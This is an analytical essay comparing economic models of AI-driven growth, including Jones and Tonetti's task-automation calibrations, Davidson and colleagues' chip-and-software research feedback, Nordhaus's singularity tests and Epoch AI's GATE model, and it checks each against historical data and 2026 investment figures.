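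Φ also depends on σ, the elasticity between tasks. With the automation rate at 1.7 percent and starting growth at 3 percent, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3, while lowering σ to 0.2 reduces Φ to 0.88. Bayesian Investor, writing about the model in July 2026, gives σ as 0.2 and the automation rate as about 2 percent. These values would bring Φ back to 1.0, which may be why the private business results hardly changed after March.

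### Research on chips and software

Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas for the whole economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in a working paper first circulated as *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, separate research by field, because progress in one field can speed up another. Better chips help AI systems do more research on software, and better software increases the research each chip can do. Growth explodes if the feedback across all the fields is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns within them, even if no single field meets that condition on its own.

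In their calibration the threshold is only about 13 percent automation, and automating hardware research has a larger effect than automating software research.

A simplified example shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the research on both chips and software, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is one, and the number of chips is fixed. AI's capacity to do research is the performance of its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If that capacity rises by 1 percent, total research in each field rises by f percent. Let r be the percentage improvement that a field eventually gets from 1 percent more research. AI's capacity then rises by a further f × (r for chips + r for software) percent, and growth explodes if this is more than 1 percent.

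Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, which makes r about 5 for chips. The figure for software is much less certain, but if it is 1 and AI helps with both, the threshold for f is 1/(5 + 1), or 17 percent. If AI helped only with chips, the threshold would be 20 percent. If it helped only with software, AI would have to do all the research just to reach the boundary. Hardware matters more in this example because chip research has had much higher returns, although nobody knows whether those returns will last as transistors approach physical limits.

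Adding the loop through the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more chips and more research, would lower the threshold further.

Bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth. The fraction f is AI's weight in research, and it stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is one. If the elasticity is instead 0.5 and AI starts with a weight of 20 percent, the feedback is initially 0.20 × 6, or 1.2, and growth begins to accelerate. But as AI gets better at its tasks, human tasks become relatively scarcer and their weight rises. By the time AI's capacity has grown by 25 percent relative to that of human researchers, its weight has fallen to 17 percent and the feedback to one. After a tenfold increase, the weight is 2.4 percent and the feedback is about 0.15. The acceleration therefore ends early unless AI keeps taking over more research tasks.

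The same mechanism holds down the capital share when tasks are complements. It suggests that a threshold of 13 percent is informative only if AI can easily make up for missing human work in research, or if automation continues well past the threshold. Chip research requires physical experiments and very expensive factories, so an elasticity of one is an optimistic assumption.

### Why the forecasts differ on speed

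Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent is a threshold for how strong the loop must be to make growth explosive, not a prediction of when growth would explode. The rough formula for Jones and Tonetti's model shows that an economy slightly above such a threshold could take centuries to explode. Jones and Tonetti simulate the whole path, including the decades before machines take over the difficult tasks.

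The two papers also put AI into different parts of the economy. Davidson and colleagues concentrate on AI research, where progress has been fast and results feed directly into more AI research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, from farming to retail, and ideas become harder to find at the rate typical of the whole economy. A breakthrough in chip design therefore can't speed up chip design until weak links in the rest of the economy improve too. The model probably understates how quickly AI research could accelerate, but it better describes how quickly the gains would show up in GDP, since AI research is still a small part of economic output.

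Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and people in the AI industry largely to weak links, and cites the January draft's gain of 4 percent by 2040. Weak links can't be the whole explanation, because the two calibrations in the March draft have the same σ but put income in 2040 at 3 percent and 140 percent above its old trend. The calibrations differ in how fast machines improve, and therefore in how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

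Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the faster case of the newer simulations. He attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will match a typical person at general-purpose work. He expects this around 2030, and he reads the slower calibration as putting it in the 2040s or later. He also objects that the calibration data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many different tasks.

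That objection applies somewhat to the private business calibration, which extends a trend from before such systems existed. It applies less to the computer calibration, which already assumes that every machine in the economy improves about 10 percent a year at each task. The model produces 30 percent growth by 2040 only if machines improve faster than computers have, or if the hardest tasks are much easier for machines than the history since 1950 implies. Jones uses self-driving cars to show how long the last part of a job can take. A driverless car finished the US Defense Department's desert race in 2005, more than twenty years ago.

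## How the calibrations fare against the historical record

Because the American capital share has risen, the Cobb–Douglas model can be tested on growth figures that were not used to calibrate it. In the private business accounts, capital's share rose from 0.33 in 2000 to 0.42 in 2023. If machines had taken over that much more of the work, the multiplier on TFP growth, 1/(1 − α), would have risen from 1.49 to 1.72. With unchanged TFP growth, long-run growth per person should then have risen by about 16 percent, from 2 percent a year to 2.3 percent.

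Growth in American output per person instead fell, from about 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2000 to about 1.3 percent between 2000 and 2023.

### Can the multiplier survive the slowdown?

If α rises evenly from one third to 0.42 over 23 years in the base case, growth is only about 0.1 percentage points higher on average, which is too small a difference to detect in the data. A slow transition can therefore explain why growth didn't accelerate, but not why it fell by a full percentage point.

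Alternatively, the capital share may have risen without much automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Rognlie's work for the view that much of the rise reflects housing and firms' markups over cost. Housing can't explain much here, since these accounts leave out owner-occupied homes, but markups might. Roytburg reports that corporate margins reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2026. If pure profit accounts for the whole rise, α is still about one third and the model predicts neither an acceleration nor a slowdown.

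The remaining explanation is slower TFP growth. On a steady path, TFP growth equals 1 − α times growth in output per person, so it would have to have roughly halved, from about 1.5 percent a year before 2000 to 0.8 percent after. This may well have happened, since research has become less productive. But the multiplier passes this test mainly because the test can't refute it. Economists infer TFP growth from output growth, so disappointing output growth shows up as slow TFP growth almost automatically.

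Jones makes a similar argument about the longer record. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included electricity, engines and semiconductors. He suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. He could be right, but nobody can observe how fast income would have grown without them.

The latest figures are also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers found solid recent gains in output per hour but little TFP growth since a surge after the pandemic. They took this to mean that individual employees had become more productive but the workforce as a whole had not. In growth accounting, though, output per hour can grow faster than TFP only if workers have more capital or more skill, so the simpler explanation is probably that investment accounts for much of the gap.

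### Counting the tasks that machines took over

Jones and Tonetti's historical accounting measures automation with the task counts they got from ChatGPT instead of the capital share. The counts give every task equal weight:

| Year | Tasks done by machines | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

Under Cobb–Douglas, spending shares are fixed, so the two columns should match if tasks are equally important. But by 2023 the first is almost twice the second. If α had also followed the task count from 0.33 to 0.81, with the base case's other numbers, total growth would have climbed from 3 percent a year in 1950 to almost 6 percent in 2023, but actual growth after 2000 averaged about 2 percent. So either the count is badly wrong or tasks are complements.

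Jones and Tonetti assume complements, with σ at 0.3, and split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = growth from people and everything else + capital share × machine advantage

The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. As with any gradual automation, the gain comes after a machine takes over a task, when performance on that task starts to improve at the pace of machines.

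For private business since 1950, this gives the machine advantage of 3.6 points a year that their slower forecast depends on. The calculation requires that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti defend this condition with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complex mathematics, tends to be easy for machines. If machines took over tasks that used little labour, the true advantage could be smaller.

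Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to roughly zero by 2023, leaving the machine advantage with almost no effect on growth. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. If automation had instead stopped in 1987, the loss would have been 20 percent in computers, 50 percent in retail and software, and 57 percent in motor vehicles. The exercise assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly with no new tasks to use them on, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge need not be true.

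The results depend heavily on the task count:

| Private business | Main estimate | Automation rate halved | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from people and everything else | −0.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | −0.9% |
| Machine advantage, points a year | 3.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 87% | not given | 57% | 134% |

The first row shows upper limits and the other two show lower limits. Jones and Tonetti leave the lost growth blank for the halved automation rate, but their formula implies a lower limit of less than 5 percent. With half the measured automation, the accounting no longer shows that automation mattered much.

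Each tenth of a point in the automation rate changes the machine advantage by about 0.4 points. This sensitivity probably explains much of the change between drafts. The February 2026 figures, according to Markus' Academy, were an automation rate of 2 percent a year and an advantage of 5 points. Lowering the rate to 1.7 percent, as in the March draft, would reduce the advantage by 1.2 points. The advantage falls to zero at a rate of roughly 0.8 percent.

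The count may be too high. The published instructions for the car industry limit the AI tool to tasks that already existed in 1950, with a reminder to include those that are now fully mechanized, so the list leaves out work that people have taken on since. Jones and Tonetti treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, which is consistent with their model but doesn't remove the bias from the list. The instructions also include a question about what fraction of farms have automated each task, evidently left over from the version for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to measure its margin of error.

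Another warning sign is the productivity loss that the calibration implies. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, so everything other than better workers and better machines must have lowered productivity by 0.6 percent a year. Over 73 years that adds up to a loss of about 35 percent, even though this category includes better products. An overestimate of automation seems the most likely explanation, though rising misallocation of resources could in principle cause such a loss. In their forecast, they let the annual loss fade to zero, which would directly add as much as 0.6 percentage points to growth, roughly the entire acceleration that their private business case shows by 2075.

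The task counts show no sign so far of the feedback loop in which automation speeds up research, which speeds up further automation. They imply that the share of remaining human tasks automated each year was 1.6 percent from 1950 to 1975, 1.9 percent from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7 percent from 2000 to 2023. This is only weak evidence against the loop, since the private business calibration predicts an acceleration too slow to notice over a few decades.

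### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching explosion

Before the current AI boom, the economist William Nordhaus designed tests for this question in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), a working paper that he later revised and published in 2021. He used "Singularity" for a point after which growth rises sharply because of advances in computing. He noted that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2012. That decline alone implies nothing about total growth, because an economy also needs labour, energy and materials.

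Growth in his model depends on whether information can replace those other things. Suppose that information receives 4 percent of spending and that its productivity grows 20 percent a year faster than the rest of the economy's. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.5, its share of spending rises to about 24 percent after twenty years, and total growth moves towards the information sector's rate. With an elasticity of 0.5, its share falls to about 0.6 percent, and its progress adds almost nothing to total growth.

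The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six empirical tests from Nordhaus's published paper. Productivity growth should speed up as an explosion approaches, but it had been slowing. The capital share should approach 100 percent. Both the capital share and information technology's share of the capital stock were rising, but at those rates an explosion would still be a century or more away. Nordhaus concluded that it would not come before 2100.

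The capital-share test gives much the same result on newer data. The capital share rose by 0.39 percentage points a year from 2000 to 2023, and at that pace it would take another 148 years to reach 100 percent. The non-labour share in the headline statistics has risen at nearly the same rate since 2017 and would take about 140 years. Productivity growth has stopped slowing, but growth in output per hour since late 2019 only matches its average since 1947.

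These tests would give little warning of some kinds of explosion. Extrapolating the capital share makes sense if information gradually replaces everything else. But when tasks are complements, growth can explode while the share stays at about 37 percent, as in the baseline case of Jones and Tonetti's computer calibration. Nordhaus's evidence therefore counts against an explosion already under way through easy substitution, but much less against one that would begin when machines take over the last bottleneck tasks.

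### The GATE model

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, took a more ambitious approach in *GATE* (2025). Its model of the world economy has three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. The second calculates which tasks AI can do with that computing power and how many "digital workers" it can supply for them. The third calculates output and how much of it to reinvest. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise the long-run welfare of a representative household.

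With the default settings, output is:

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

T combines all the tasks of human and digital workers, and K is capital other than computers. The capital exponent of 0.35 is the conventional value, and users can set it from 0.2 to 0.6. Ordinary capital depreciates by 6.5 percent a year and computing hardware by 30 percent. The elasticity between labour tasks is about 0.61. Epoch AI based this figure on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, so it may be too high.

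If AI supplies unlimited labour for 30 percent of tasks, the displaced workers move to the other 70 percent, and the capital stock K stays fixed, output rises by 80 percent. Lowering the elasticity to 0.3 reduces the gain to 39 percent, a larger effect than raising the capital exponent to 0.42, which reduces it to 69 percent. If the 80 percent gain arrived over five years, growth would be about 12 percent a year before any extra investment in ordinary capital.

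The model's default starting capital stock is inconsistent with a growing economy. Epoch AI estimated it by dividing a saving rate of 27 percent by a depreciation rate of 6 percent, which gives 4.5 years of world output, or $450 trillion. This is right only if output isn't growing, because the capital-output ratio is K/Y = s/(g + δ), where g is output growth. At 3 percent growth, the same inputs give about $300 trillion. The error probably makes the model's growth projections more conservative, since an economy that starts with too much capital has less left to accumulate. In the model, TFP is also constant and the labour force grows by 0.25 percent a year, so without AI it could not sustain growth close to today's rate.

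Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth, which they define as more than 30 percent a year, requires AI that can do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. The model predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

They then added three frictions: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks. Even with all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

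### The missing $25 trillion

In GATE's default simulation, the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24 percent of world output. With the research and uncertainty frictions switched on, it was still about $16 trillion, or 15 percent. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms had capital expenditures of $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasters expect about twice that in 2026. GATE's figure is broader, because it covers other firms and countries and includes research. But even if the true 2025 total was three times what those five firms spent, the default simulation was about twenty times too high.

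The growth prediction looks no better at the end of 2026. Roytburg reports that American output grew at an annual rate of 1.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, with 0.3 percent more hours worked. The AI boom adds less to output than to investment because many of the servers are imported. An imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to measured output. Net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. These imports can't explain the gap between GATE's prediction and actual growth, because GATE predicts output for the whole world, including the countries that make the servers. World output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year.

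Potlogea and Ho don't defend the 2027 number. They say the model is meant for qualitative lessons, and that the main one, that AI can speed up growth well before full automation, survives many changes to the assumptions. They also note that some economists criticize the model for leaving out slow adoption and the difficulty of building robots, while some AI researchers criticize it for leaving out AI's effect on general research and the possibility of very rapid software improvement. These omissions push the results in opposite directions, which is a good reason for wide uncertainty but doesn't show that the errors cancel.

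They defend their investment figures by arguing that the world may be spending far too little. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner could be worth an enormous outlay. They also list reasons why investors might hold back, including regulation, taxes and uncertainty about robots, but admit that they can't identify the main one. Some underinvestment is plausible, but a factor of twenty or more is hard to believe when the firms involved are already doubling their spending in a year. It is more likely that the model gives its planner too much certainty about the returns.

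The two failed predictions are closely connected, because GATE's early growth depends on the spending. Under the model's default settings, the easiest tasks that AI can't yet do require a training run about 60,000 times larger, in effective computation, than the largest one at the start of 2025. Developers can make up part of the difference by using more computation when they run a system. On the trend Epoch AI cites in the appendix, training runs would take about a decade to grow that much. The model's planner closes the gap in a couple of years by devoting a quarter of world output to it.

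Slow growth in 2026 is therefore evidence mainly against GATE's assumption that investment will follow the planner's optimum. It provides little evidence about whether the model's production function or its capital share of 0.35 is right. A fairer test would feed actual AI spending into the model and compare the automation and growth it predicts with what happens. Until someone does that, GATE's result that growth accelerates at 30 percent automation shows what its equations imply, but is weaker evidence about when the acceleration will come.
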